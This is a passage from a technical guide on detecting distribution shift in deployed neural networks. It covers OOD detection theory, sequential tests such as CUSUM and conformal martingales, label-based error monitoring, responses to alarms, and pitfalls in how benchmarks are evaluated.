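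If the operator knew the OOD distribution, the best test would flag the inputs with the highest ratio

(how common *x* is among OOD inputs) / (how common *x* is among ordinary inputs)

The calibration set helps estimate how likely an input is in normal data, but not how likely it is in shifted data. Li and colleagues give the example of a collection with 1,000 breeds of dogs and 10 breeds of cats. If half the pictures show cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A detector that treats rare inputs as suspicious will rate every dog as more suspicious than every cat, which doesn't help an operator who wants to detect other animals.

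A test is uniformly most powerful if no other test with the same false alarm rate detects the alternative more often, whichever alternative is true. No such test exists for OOD detection unless the designer knows the test distribution, for the same reason that no choice of layers is best for every shift. Haroush and colleagues add that every reasonable detection method is the most powerful one in some setting. A method may therefore win a benchmark only because the benchmark suits it.

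Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter. For example, suppose half of a support bot's users leave, and everyone who stays sends prompts with drift scores below the old median. The distribution has changed, but a new prompt outranks a random old one only 25% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.25. A threshold that flagged 5% of the old prompts now flags none. The same construction works for any score, however well it describes ordinary inputs.

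### When detection is learnable

These results leave open what an operator would have to assume for detection to work. In learning theory, OOD detection is learnable if an algorithm that sees enough ordinary inputs can get close to the lowest possible error rate on a mixture of ordinary and OOD inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, 2024) proves that detection is not learnable in several scenarios, but the conditions behind those proofs may not hold in practice. The paper also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for learnability in some practical cases.

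Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that a detector can be impossible to learn from ordinary inputs alone, even when ordinary and OOD inputs never coincide. Their proof involves detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. If all OOD inputs equal the excluded number, a single OOD example would reveal it, but no finite sample of ordinary inputs can. The detector must either flag every number absent from the sample, which includes nearly all new ordinary inputs, or risk missing every OOD input.

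This disproved a 2022 conjecture by Fang and coauthors that, when a perfect detector exists, any family of detectors simple enough to learn from labeled data can also be learned from ordinary inputs alone. Garov and Chaudhuri also show that if a share *α* of inputs is OOD, every learning method has an expected error rate of at least *α*(1 − *α*) on some pair of non-overlapping distributions. With 5% OOD inputs, that bound is 4.75%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an error rate of 5%.

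Stronger assumptions make learning possible. The table separates cases where learning succeeds eventually from those where the operator can also calculate the required sample size in advance.

| What the operator knows | Eventual success guaranteed? | Sample size known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and OOD inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known width separates them | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |
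| They don't overlap, and the density of one group changes at a limited, known rate | Yes | Only if ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size |

In the second case, where every OOD input lies more than a distance *τ* from every ordinary one, the monitor can accept any input within *τ* of a calibration input. This nearest-neighbor detector never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms decrease as the calibration set grows and covers more of the ordinary region. The third assumption works for a similar reason. If a group's density can't change abruptly, it must approach zero near the boundary, so few of that group's inputs lie close to the other group.

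The required sample can still be enormous. If ordinary inputs fill a ball in *n* dimensions and the gap is half the ball's radius, covering the ball takes at least 2ⁿ calibration inputs, which is 1,024 for ten dimensions and more than 10¹⁵⁴ for a layer of 512 units. Real activations usually occupy a much smaller part of the space, which may be one reason detectors work better in practice than this worst case would imply. Garov and Chaudhuri likewise suggest that real data and benchmarks may have favorable properties.

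The guarantee also requires the gap to exist in the monitored activations. Dogs and cats look different in photographs, but the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave them overlapping features in its last layer, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. For the same reason, a drift score gives no guarantee against inputs deliberately designed to produce ordinary activations.

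## Watching a stream of inputs and deciding whether a drift matters

A shift too small to flag in any single input can become obvious when the monitor compares a window of consecutive inputs with the calibration set. This comparison shows whether the stream has changed, but finding out whether the network's answers have got worse usually takes other evidence.

### Why a window detects more than single inputs

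Suppose the drift scores of ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with an SD of 1, and a change in traffic raises their mean by 0.3. A threshold that flagged 5% of inputs now flags 8.9%, and the AUROC between new and old inputs is only 0.58. But the average of 100 independent scores has an SD of just 0.1, so the same shift moves it by three SDs:

*z* = 0.3 / √(1/100) = 3

This assumes that the operator knows the reference mean exactly. If the mean comes from 199 calibration inputs, its own error adds to the noise:

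*z* = 0.3 / √(1/100 + 1/199) ≈ 2.4

Both figures are averages over many windows. At a 1% false alarm rate, the monitor would detect the shift in 75% of windows with an exact mean and in 55% with the estimated one. Longer windows help only up to a point, because they don't reduce the calibration error. With 199 calibration inputs, the average *z* can't exceed 0.3 × √199, or 4.2, however long the window is.

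The calibration error also repeats in every window. If the calibration mean is one standard error too low and the operator treats it as exact, ordinary windows of 1,000 inputs will have an average *z* of 2.2 instead of 0.

Dependence between inputs weakens the evidence further. If each score has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, 100 inputs carry about as much information as 33 independent ones, and *z* drops from 3 to 1.7. An operator who ignored the correlation would get false alarms in about 17% of windows instead of 5%. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* explains that language-model traffic is rarely independent because users adapt to earlier replies, and retrieved documents and tool outputs feed into later prompts.

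One remedy is to calibrate on whole windows. The operator computes the statistic for many past windows of ordinary traffic and ranks each new window among them. A 5% threshold needs at least 19 such windows, or 1,900 inputs, and they must be far enough apart to be roughly independent.

### Comparing two samples

A test on the mean misses any change that leaves the mean where it was. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distributions of a score:

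*D* = the largest value of |*F*_window(*x*) − *F*_calibration(*x*)| over all *x*

where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. With 100 inputs in the window and 199 in the calibration set, *D* exceeds about 0.166 in 5% of unchanged windows. If the SD of the scores fell from 1 to 0.1 while the mean stayed the same, the true distributions would differ by as much as 0.40, which the test would detect easily. For a simple shift in a normal mean, comparing the means is more powerful.

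The test handles one number at a time. An operator could run it on each of a layer's 4,096 units, but that gives 4,096 chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the units raises the cutoff for *D* to about 0.30, so small shifts go undetected.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features of a layer at once. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, compute it on a network's internal features:

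MMD² = ‖average of *φ*(*r*) over the window − average of *φ*(*r*) over the calibration set‖²

Here *r* is an input's activation vector and *φ* turns it into a longer list of features. The monitor can compute MMD² from a kernel *k*(*r*, *r*′), which measures how similar two vectors are, without computing *φ*. MMD² equals the average similarity within the window, plus the average within the calibration set, minus twice the average between them. With the commonly used Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

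To find the cutoff, the operator can pool the 299 vectors, split them at random into groups of 100 and 199 many times, and record how large MMD² gets by chance. This method assumes the vectors are exchangeable, so the cutoff is invalid if the inputs are dependent.

The simplest *φ* leaves the vector unchanged, so MMD² is the squared distance between the two mean vectors. Even this version can detect some shifts that a distance score dilutes. One example is a shift of 3 in one of 1,000 uncorrelated features, each with an SD of 1. Averaging the inputs' squared Mahalanobis distances over a window of 100 gives a *z* of only 1.6, but the squared distance between the mean vectors rises from an average of 15.0 to 24.0, with an SD of 0.67 in unchanged windows.

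That result requires every input in the window to shift. If only one in ten does, the mean moves by 0.3, the squared distance rises by 0.09, and the test has almost no chance of detecting the shift.

### Why repeating a test raises false alarms

A test with a 5% false alarm rate produces about eight false alarms a week if the operator runs it every hour on fresh data. The chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 71%.

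Rerunning the test on all the data so far doesn't solve the problem, because each rerun gives random fluctuations another chance to cause a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes and computed a standard lower bound on their true average, with a permitted error rate of 10%. When they checked the bound once, at a sample size fixed in advance, it was wrong about 10% of the time. When they recomputed it as data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%. With unlimited checks, an error is certain.

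The operator could instead divide the 5% among all future tests. In one scheme that Podkopaev and Ramdas consider, the *i*-th test gets a share of 6/(*π*²*i*²). The 24th test is then allowed a false alarm rate of only 0.005%, so it misses most real shifts. The correction is too strict because it doesn't account for successive tests sharing most of their data. Sequential methods are more efficient because they control the false alarm rate over the whole monitoring process.

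### CUSUM

The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, dates from 1954. It keeps a running total of the evidence for a shift:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *δ*/2)

where *z*ₜ is the latest standardized drift score and *δ* is the shift the operator wants to detect. The total starts at zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it exceeds a threshold *h*. Ordinary inputs lower the total by *δ*/2 on average, while a shift of *δ* raises it by the same amount. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't delay the detection of a later shift.

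Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, give a standard approximation for the expected number of steps until an alarm. For independent, normally distributed scores with an SD of 1, it is

(e^(−2*ϑb*) + 2*ϑb* − 1) / (2*ϑ*²)

where *ϑ* is the true shift minus *δ*/2, and *b* is *h* + 1.166. With no shift, the formula gives the expected time to a false alarm. With a shift, it gives the expected detection delay. The table uses *δ* = 0.3 and *h* = 19.25.

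| True shift in SDs | Expected inputs until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 930 |
| 0.3 | 114 |
| 1.0 | 23 |

A support bot with 1,000 prompts a day would have a false alarm about every ten days. Raising *h* makes false alarms much rarer and delays detection only modestly. Darabi and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the expected time to a false alarm, which for normal scores is e^(*δh*). Here, that bound is only about 320 inputs. To guarantee 10,000, the operator would have to raise *h* to 30.7, and detecting the 0.3 shift would then take about 190 inputs.

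CUSUM is very sensitive to error in the calibration mean, because it adds the same error at every step. With 199 calibration inputs, an estimate one standard error too low shortens the expected time to a false alarm from 10,000 inputs to about 1,700. An estimate one standard error too high lengthens it to about 85,000, but it also makes real shifts take longer to detect.

Darabi and colleagues tested the false alarm target in 135 simulated settings. With 100 calibration windows, their standard threshold met the target in 113. Most of the failures were in settings with strong radio signals, where the monitored error occasionally became very large and the threshold's formula underestimated how often. A threshold based on the observed tail met the target in 128 settings with 100 calibration windows and in all 135 with 200. This threshold lengthened detection delays, by a median of 22% in the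 run where they measured delay. The simulated windows were independent, so the tests don't show how the method would perform on the correlated windows of a single user.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran CUSUM on language models that choose from a list of options. Each stream had 200 ordinary inputs followed by 200 that were partly or entirely shifted. The score was the distance from an input's final-layer activations to those of nearby reference inputs. When all 200 later inputs came from a new domain or included requests that no option covered, CUSUM detected 97% to 98% of the streams, after 6 to 12 inputs on average.

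The same detector found at most 1% of shifts in how often each answer was the correct one, such as a run of news stories mostly about one topic. Each story still resembled the reference stories, so its distance was ordinary. A chi-squared test that compared how often the model gave each answer recently with how often it usually did found 95% of these shifts on the smaller model and 99% on the larger one. Its false alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the 5% target. A two-sample test on the activations might also find such shifts, because it compares the mix of inputs as well as their distances.

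### Betting against exchangeability

Conformal test martingales replace the normal distribution with ranks. If the stream is exchangeable and the monitor ranks each new input among all the earlier ones, with random tie-breaking, the resulting p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against this at each step. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, multiply the money by

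1 + *ε*(*p* − 0.5)

where *ε* is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones and 0 for no bet. A bet on small values multiplies the money by 1.4 if *p* is 0.1, and by 0.6 if *p* is 0.9. On an unchanged stream the average factor is exactly 1, so no betting strategy can expect to make a profit. A result called Ville's inequality then states that the probability of ever reaching *c* times the starting amount is at most 1/*c*. An operator who raises an alarm at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs and however often anyone looks.

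For the shift of 0.3 SDs, a bet on small p-values grows the money by about 4% per input if the reference sample is large, so reaching 100 units takes about 110 inputs. But before the shift, the same bet typically loses more than 4% per input, which would leave only about 1% of the money after 100 ordinary inputs. Prinster and colleagues therefore spread the money over several bets and move it between them as evidence arrives. They also offer a version that keeps starting new bets. It reacts faster to late shifts, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits only how soon a false alarm comes on average.

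Shifted inputs that join the reference can also hide the drift, just as frequent recalibration can.

WATCH adds weights to the p-values so that the monitor can adapt to mild changes in the inputs. It runs two martingales:

- The main one ranks prediction errors, so it needs the true answers. Once the inputs change, it reweights the calibration data to match them.
- The other ranks how unusual the inputs are and needs no answers.

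If both martingales rise, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting to compensate. If only the main one rises, the relation between inputs and right answers has probably changed. In a test on medical spending data, the inputs changed but the prediction intervals stayed as reliable as intended. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm anyway, while the weighted one did not.

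The weighted p-values are independent only under an extra condition that the first versions of the paper left out. The condition is that a new input may depend on which inputs came before it but not on their order. Independent inputs meet this condition, but the turns of a conversation usually don't.

### Drift without harm, and harm without drift

A monitor can detect drift perfectly and still predict errors poorly. Darabi and colleagues could measure both abilities in their wireless study because a radio simulation provides the correct answers.

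A phone's signal reaches the base station distorted by buildings, movement and interference between paths. To decode it, the receiver has to estimate the distortion, and phones help by sending pilots, which are symbols the receiver knows in advance. Darabi and colleagues trained a small neural network to make the estimate from the pilots. Their monitor hides six of the 24 groups of pilots from the network and checks its estimates at those positions:

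estimated error = average squared difference from the hidden measurements − estimated noise variance

The pilots used to check an estimate must be kept out of the estimation. Checking estimates against pilots the estimator had already used favored a conventional estimator over the network in 129 of 130 simulated conditions, including 39 of the 40 in which the network was better.

They compared this monitor with one that measures drift in the network's activations and another that measures drift in its inputs. Each monitor's threshold flagged 5% of windows in one familiar radio environment. The table shows how often each monitor raised alarms across all the conditions.

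| Monitor | Alarms in harmful windows | Alarms in benign windows |
|---|---|---|
| Error on hidden pilots | 82% | 9% |
| Activation drift | 58% | 34% |
| Input drift | 38% | 31% |

A window counts as "harmful" if the network's error was at least 1.5 times its error in the familiar environment at the same signal strength, and "benign" if it was at most 1.2 times. Windows in between count as neither. The middle column is therefore the detection rate for harmful windows. The last column is the alarm rate on benign windows, which differs from the usual false alarm rate because many of these windows came from environments that really were different. An activation alarm on one of them may correctly detect drift that the operator doesn't need to fix.

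With averaging over five windows, the hidden-pilot monitor improved, raising alarms in 96% of harmful windows and 8% of benign ones. The activation monitor's alarm rate in benign windows rose from 34% to 60%, because the additional data made it better at detecting harmless drift.

In one environment absent from training, the network's error was 0.99 to 1.09 times its level in the familiar environment, yet the activation monitor flagged 59% of windows. The monitor missed the increase in error when a phone in the familiar environment moved at 60 kilometers per hour, although the error reached 2.7 times its usual level at high signal strength.

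Saeed and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. An error predictor that used only activation distances had AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50, about the same as guessing. Some unfamiliar requests were easy, and some ordinary-looking knowledge questions got confident wrong answers.

The hidden-pilot method works because the pilots provide measurements of the quantity the network estimates, with noise that is independent of its estimate. Few tasks have such a signal. A weather forecast can be checked against the actual weather once the day arrives, but a photograph given to a cat-dog classifier contains no separate measurement of the correct label. A language model's predictions can be scored against the words of a prompt, but this measures how predictable the prompt is, not whether the reply is correct.

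Even a built-in error signal may not measure the kind of error that does harm. When the receiver chose between the network and the conventional estimator by their hidden-pilot error, it failed to decode 33% to 39% of data blocks on a schedule of changing environments. With the conventional estimator throughout, it failed on only 16% to 17%. The network's total error was often smaller, but more of it lay in the direction that disrupts decoding. Choosing by the error in that direction alone reduced the failure rate to between 19% and 20%.

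### Tracking the error rate with a few labels

If people can supply the right answers for some inputs, the operator can monitor errors directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas raise an alarm when

*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + tolerance

where *U*₀ is an upper confidence bound on the error rate before deployment and *L*ₜ is a lower confidence bound on the error rate since. The lower bound is valid at all times together, so the operator can check it after every label. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

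Suppose a classifier has a 10% error rate on its test data and the operator tolerates a rise of five percentage points. In one of their simulations, estimating the error rate from 1,000 labeled test inputs left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points. With the same uncertainty here, the alarm would sound once the lower bound on the error rate in deployment passed 17.5% (10 + 2.5 + 5).

The method separates shifts that people find hard to tell apart. Podkopaev and Ramdas blurred, moved and scribbled on images of handwritten digits. Only moving the digit consistently raised the network's error rate by more than the ten-point tolerance, although it looks like the mildest change to a person.

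When the error rate can change over time, the test tracks its average since deployment, which delays the detection of late shifts. If the classifier runs for 10,000 inputs at 10% error and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 6,000 inputs to pass 17.5%, even if every input has a label. Starting a fresh test at each step avoids this problem but gives a weaker guarantee on the average time to a false alarm. According to *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), such methods detect a harmful shift sooner when the error rises more.

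WATCH also uses labels, and it was faster in the comparison by Prinster and colleagues. With the chance of ever raising a false alarm limited to 1%, it detected harmful shifts in three datasets after an average of 116, 190 and 173 inputs, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. But an alarm from WATCH's martingale means only that the errors have changed in a way the weights don't explain, while an alarm from Podkopaev and Ramdas's method means that the error rate has passed a limit the operator chose.

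An operator can stretch a few labels further by adding guesses from another model. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the labeled inputs to correct the bias in those guesses. In the simplest version, the estimate is

error with guessed labels on the unlabeled inputs + error with true labels on the labeled inputs − error with guessed labels on the labeled inputs

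If these are 12%, 18% and 14%, the estimated error rate is 16%. The estimate is unbiased even when the guesses are bad, but bad guesses don't make it more precise. Because the correction comes from true labels, the limit on false alarms holds regardless of how good the guesses are.

Zhang and colleagues point out that tests that use no labels rely on assumptions about how well the deployed model is calibrated, which are hard to check, and that these tests usually need many inputs. No amount of unlabeled data can remove the need for assumptions. For example, if a bank changes its refund policy, customers may send its bot exactly the same questions as before. The bot's activations and replies will also be the same, but the replies will now be wrong.

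### Responding to an alarm

The cheaper and more reversible a response is, the less evidence it needs.

| Response | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Collect labels | A drift alarm |
| Send inputs to a person | Enough real problems among the flagged inputs to justify the work |
| Abstain | A score that ranks wrong answers above right ones on the new inputs |
| Fall back to another system | Better results from that system on the new inputs |
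| Retrain | Labels from the new traffic, and a test on inputs kept out of training |

**Collecting labels** is usually the right first step, because a drift alarm alone doesn't establish harm. The labels should come from a random sample of recent inputs. Labeling only flagged inputs measures their error rate, which may be far from the overall rate. Lamaakal and colleagues sample at random from a recent window and compute an upper bound on its error rate. While the bound stays below a limit, their controller allows normal operation and lightweight corrections. When the bound rises above the limit, the system stops answering or hands over to a person, and may then restore an older model or retrain.

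Here the system needs strong evidence of safety before it may continue, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas require strong evidence of harm before they raise an alarm. Gathering evidence of safety takes labels. Even if a random sample contains no errors, it takes 29 labels to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 10%, and continuous checking takes more.

**Sending inputs to a person** takes reviewers' time, and when real problems are rare, most of the alarms they check can be false. Reviewers may also find that the fault lies outside the network. Naveed and colleagues note that mistakes in data preparation can pass unnoticed into a model that works properly, in which case the data needs to be fixed.

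**Abstaining** helps only if the system is more accurate on the inputs it still answers. Saeed and colleagues switched to a stricter threshold after an alarm, aiming to keep the error rate on answered inputs at or below 10%. On knowledge questions, the share of streams that exceeded this limit fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model and from 100% to 84% for the larger one. When the smaller model received requests that often matched none of the options, the share rose from 20% to 38%. The stricter threshold reduced the share of inputs answered from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers more accurate.

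Deciding whether to fall back to another system requires comparing the two, since both may have got worse. Darabi and colleagues used either the network or the conventional estimator, whichever had the lower hidden-pilot error in the previous window. In the worst condition, the squared error was less than 1.4 times that of the better estimator. When activation drift triggered the fallback instead, the worst squared error was about 135 times that of the better estimator.

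Retraining can also make a network worse. Darabi and colleagues adapted their network to new conditions without labels, and after 200 training steps its error was 1.2 to 5.4 times as large as before. Saeed and colleagues trained on labeled data and accepted an update only if it improved accuracy on 80 new held-out inputs by more than chance would explain and lowered accuracy on older kinds of input by at most five percentage points. The procedure rejected every update offered when nothing had shifted. On the larger model, it also rejected improvements of 2.5 to 7.5 points, because 80 inputs were too few to confirm them.

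Recalibrating the monitor on recent traffic stops the alarm but doesn't correct the network's errors, so the operator should find the cause of the drift before recalibrating.

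## Testing a drift monitor before relying on it

A published detection rate applies to one network, one calibration set and a few kinds of shift, so operators have to measure the rate again on their own network and traffic. They should do the test's four steps in order so that early results can't influence the monitor.

### Freeze the monitor

Before looking at any test results, the operator chooses the layers, the score, the threshold and whether high or low scores count as unusual. Otherwise, a useless score can appear to detect a shift by chance. Suppose a score is unrelated to the shift, and the operator tests it on 50 ordinary and 50 shifted inputs. Its AUROC averages 0.5 over repeated tests. If the operator looks at the results and then picks whichever direction gives the higher AUROC, the average rises to about 0.55. Also picking the best of 32 layers raises it to about 0.64 if the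 layers' scores are independent.

A result produced by this kind of selection disappears on a second set of inputs. The operator needs to repeat this step after any later change to the network or the monitor.

### Count false alarms on fresh ordinary inputs

The operator then runs new ordinary inputs from deployment through the frozen monitor. If the target false alarm rate is 5%, about 50 of 1,000 independent inputs should raise an alarm, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 75 would be strong evidence that this monitor's false alarm rate is above 5%.

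A count of 75 could come from an unlucky but representative calibration set, or from one that doesn't represent deployment. A threshold set from 199 inputs has an actual false alarm rate that varies by about 1.5 percentage points between calibration sets, so the count of alarms would have an SD of about 17 across many such monitors. More calibration data would reduce this variation. A count of 150 almost certainly means that the calibration set doesn't represent deployment, while a count of 10 suggests contamination.

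The operator should also count alarms by group. In the support-bot example with false alarm rates of 3% for English and 23% for Spanish, 900 English prompts would produce 27 alarms and 100 Spanish prompts would produce 23. The total of 50 is the expected number, so the overall test would miss the problem. But the Spanish prompts should have produced only about 5 alarms, with an SD of 2.2. With 20 groups, about one will fall outside its 95% range by chance, so the operator should test a surprising group on a second sample before changing the monitor.

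### Measure detection on shifts chosen in advance

The operator lists the shifts that matter before seeing how the monitor handles them. For a support bot, these might be questions about a product it doesn't cover, a new language, text garbled by a broken web form, and prompt injections. Some shifts should be close to ordinary use, because distant ones are usually easy to detect. At least one should be of a kind that nobody used to develop the monitor. With 200 inputs per shift, the standard error of each detection rate is at most 3.5 percentage points.

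A test should report a separate detection rate for each shift. Rates of 98%, 95%, 90% and 6% average 72%, which hides the failure on the fourth shift. With a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary inputs, a detection rate near 5% means the monitor can't distinguish shifted inputs from ordinary ones at that threshold. A rate well below 5% suggests that the monitor scores shifted inputs as less unusual than ordinary ones.

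A drift monitor also needs to be tested on harmless changes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, added a setting in which a blurry photograph of a familiar class counts as ordinary. All the methods tested did much worse in this setting than in the standard one.

If the operator adjusts the monitor after seeing these results, the shifts have become development data, and a fair test needs new ones.

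### Redraw the calibration set

Good results from a single calibration set may be due to chance. The operator therefore draws perhaps 20 sets of 199 inputs from a larger pool. For each set, the operator refits the means, covariance matrices and thresholds and repeats both measurements. If the inputs come from conversations, the operator should draw whole conversations rather than individual inputs.

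The false alarm rate should vary by about 1.5 percentage points between draws. A much wider spread suggests dependent inputs or an unstable covariance matrix. If the detection rate for one shift ranges from 30% to 80% across draws, the first result was mostly due to chance. The operator should report the range, because keeping the best draw would undo the freeze.

A monitor's AUROC can hold steady even when its reference set is too small to set a reliable threshold. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) redrew the reference set of a monitor that detects failed runs by an AI agent. The AUROC was 0.842 with all 21 successful runs and still above 0.80 with only five. But five runs are too few for the rank rule to set a threshold for a 10% false alarm rate, and with 21 runs the actual rate would have an SD of about 6 percentage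 points.

### How published results flatter a method

The best-known case of tuning a detector on the kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) image later used to test it is from Lee and colleagues. They chose their layer weights and other settings using 1,000 images from each pair of ordinary and OOD collections, then tested on other images from the same two collections. No image was in both sets, but the weights already suited the kind of OOD image in the test.

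Across the 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set tested, the average detection rate at 5% false alarms was 94.7% with this tuning and 86.2% with tuning on adversarial images instead. The drop was much larger for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD images | Detected, tuned on the same OOD collection | Detected, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.9% | 41.9% |
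| Small photographs of objects (TinyImageNet) | 90.9% | 70.3% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 90.9% | 56.6% |

*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) measured a similar effect for detectors that fit a direction in the activations to OOD examples. With ImageNet as the ordinary data, one such detector's apparent miss rate was 4.98%, but it rose to 35.32% on OOD data held out from the fitting. With CIFAR-100, the rate rose from 26.20% to 79.84%. The detector had largely learned to recognize particular OOD datasets.

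Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem in OpenOOD by tuning on OOD images whose classes don't appear in the OOD test sets. For CIFAR-10, they tune on 20 TinyImageNet classes and test on other TinyImageNet classes. Because both sets of images come from TinyImageNet, a detector could still learn traits they share, such as resolution or compression.

Tuning on artificial OOD data avoids the leak, but someone has to decide how strong the added noise or adversarial change should be. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) points out this problem and notes that earlier work leaves it out.

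Choosing the best layer for each test has the same effect as tuning the weights. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) found that the Mahalanobis distance's AUROC depended heavily on the layer when the OOD inputs were skin photographs with ink marks. To treat all methods equally, the study searched many settings and reported the best for each kind of artifact. An operator can't do that search without knowing the artifact. The nearest-neighbor detector also had five times as many settings to choose from as the Mahalanobis distance, which gave it more chances of a high score by luck.

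Other practices affect the reported figures in different ways:

- **Thresholds set on the test data.** Haroush and colleagues note that the standard benchmark sets its threshold on the ordinary test images. The false alarm rate is then 5% by construction, so the benchmark can't reveal a badly calibrated threshold.
- **Reference data scored against itself.** The agent monitor's AUROC of 0.842 came from scoring the successful runs against a reference that included them. When Naagarajan and Streif left each run out of its own reference, the AUROC fell to 0.781.
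- **Overlapping classes.** In the first version of OpenOOD, some OOD classes used for training were also in the test, which turned detection into ordinary classification with labels. Familiar objects in an OOD test set cause a different error. They usually make a good detector look worse, but they reward one that reacts only to the collection's image format. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 such images from TinyImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.
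- **Easy OOD sets.** An average over mostly easy sets, such as digits and textures, hides failures on similar objects.

Finally, a monitor can have a good AUROC but a poor detection rate at the threshold the operator will use. For example, two monitors could both have an AUROC of 0.90. In the first, ordinary and OOD scores follow normal distributions with equal SDs. In the second, 80% of OOD inputs score higher than every ordinary input, and the scores of the other 20% follow the same distribution as ordinary scores. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary inputs, the first monitor detects about 30% of OOD inputs and the second about 80%.

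| False alarm rate | First monitor detects | Second monitor detects |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 30% | 80% |

*OOD-RL-Bench* also found that CUSUM and the Mahalanobis distance had weak overall results at a fixed detection rate of 95%, even though their AUROC was useful for some kinds of anomaly. The results for detection delay differed from both, so an operator has to decide which of the three measures matters most before choosing a detector.

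### Rankings change with the network

The score that does best on a fair benchmark may not be the best one for another network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on two kinds of image classifier. On VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, scores computed from the logits did best when the OOD images resembled the training images. Scores based on the geometry of the last hidden layer became more competitive as the OOD images became less similar to the training images.

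On a fine-tuned vision transformer, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an input's activation vector lies outside the directions in which ordinary inputs vary. On VGG-13, the Mahalanobis distance was among the leading scores for distant shifts under only one of three training methods. Normalizing the features improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but rarely enough to reach the leading group. On ImageNet networks, however, the normalized version ranked first more often than any other score.

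Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which detection scores would work well from how tightly a network's classes cluster, without using any out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Their shortlists of scores worked well when transferred from VGG-13 to ResNet-18, another convolutional network. On ImageNet networks and fine-tuned transformers, the shortlists did about as well as random ones of the same size. Their main tests compare OOD images only with ordinary images that the network classified correctly, but a deployed monitor also receives misclassified ones.

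In two larger comparisons, no score was best in every case. Zhang and colleagues tested nearly 40 methods on ImageNet and found that none was consistently best across datasets. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues that tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. No detector was best for every version.

Results on images may not carry over to other data. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict physical properties of crystals, such as the refractive index. The out-of-distribution materials differed from the training materials in composition or structure, such as being carbides or having cubic symmetry. The best detector had an average AUROC of only 0.531 over 264 settings.

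In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's error was no higher on the OOD materials than on ordinary ones. In the other 153, the best detector's AUROC tended to be higher when the error increased more, and the size of that increase accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC.

Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers with OOD labels to test whether the activations could distinguish OOD materials from in-distribution ones. On two of the five prediction tasks, a linear classifier averaged an AUROC of 0.60, so the detectors had missed some usable information, though the best single detector came within 0.04 of that score. On the other three tasks, the classifier did no better than chance, even where the materials' compositions clearly differed. All 15 detectors used only the last hidden layer, so earlier layers might have worked better. Checking chemical composition directly might also work,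 but Yu and colleagues leave that to future research.

### An agent monitor and its simple baselines

The agents in Naagarajan and Streif's main test serve simulated airline and retail customers. They often end a conversation politely without completing the task, and the system reports no error. The monitor records the final layer's activations just before each step the agent takes. It scores the step by the diagonal distance of those activations from the mean for successful runs, and a run's score is the highest of its step scores.

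The test covered 660 runs, of which only 64 succeeded. The table gives AUROCs for telling failed runs from successful ones. The text-embedding score measures how far the agent's wording is from that of successful runs.

| Signal | All runs | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Transcript length | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
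| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |

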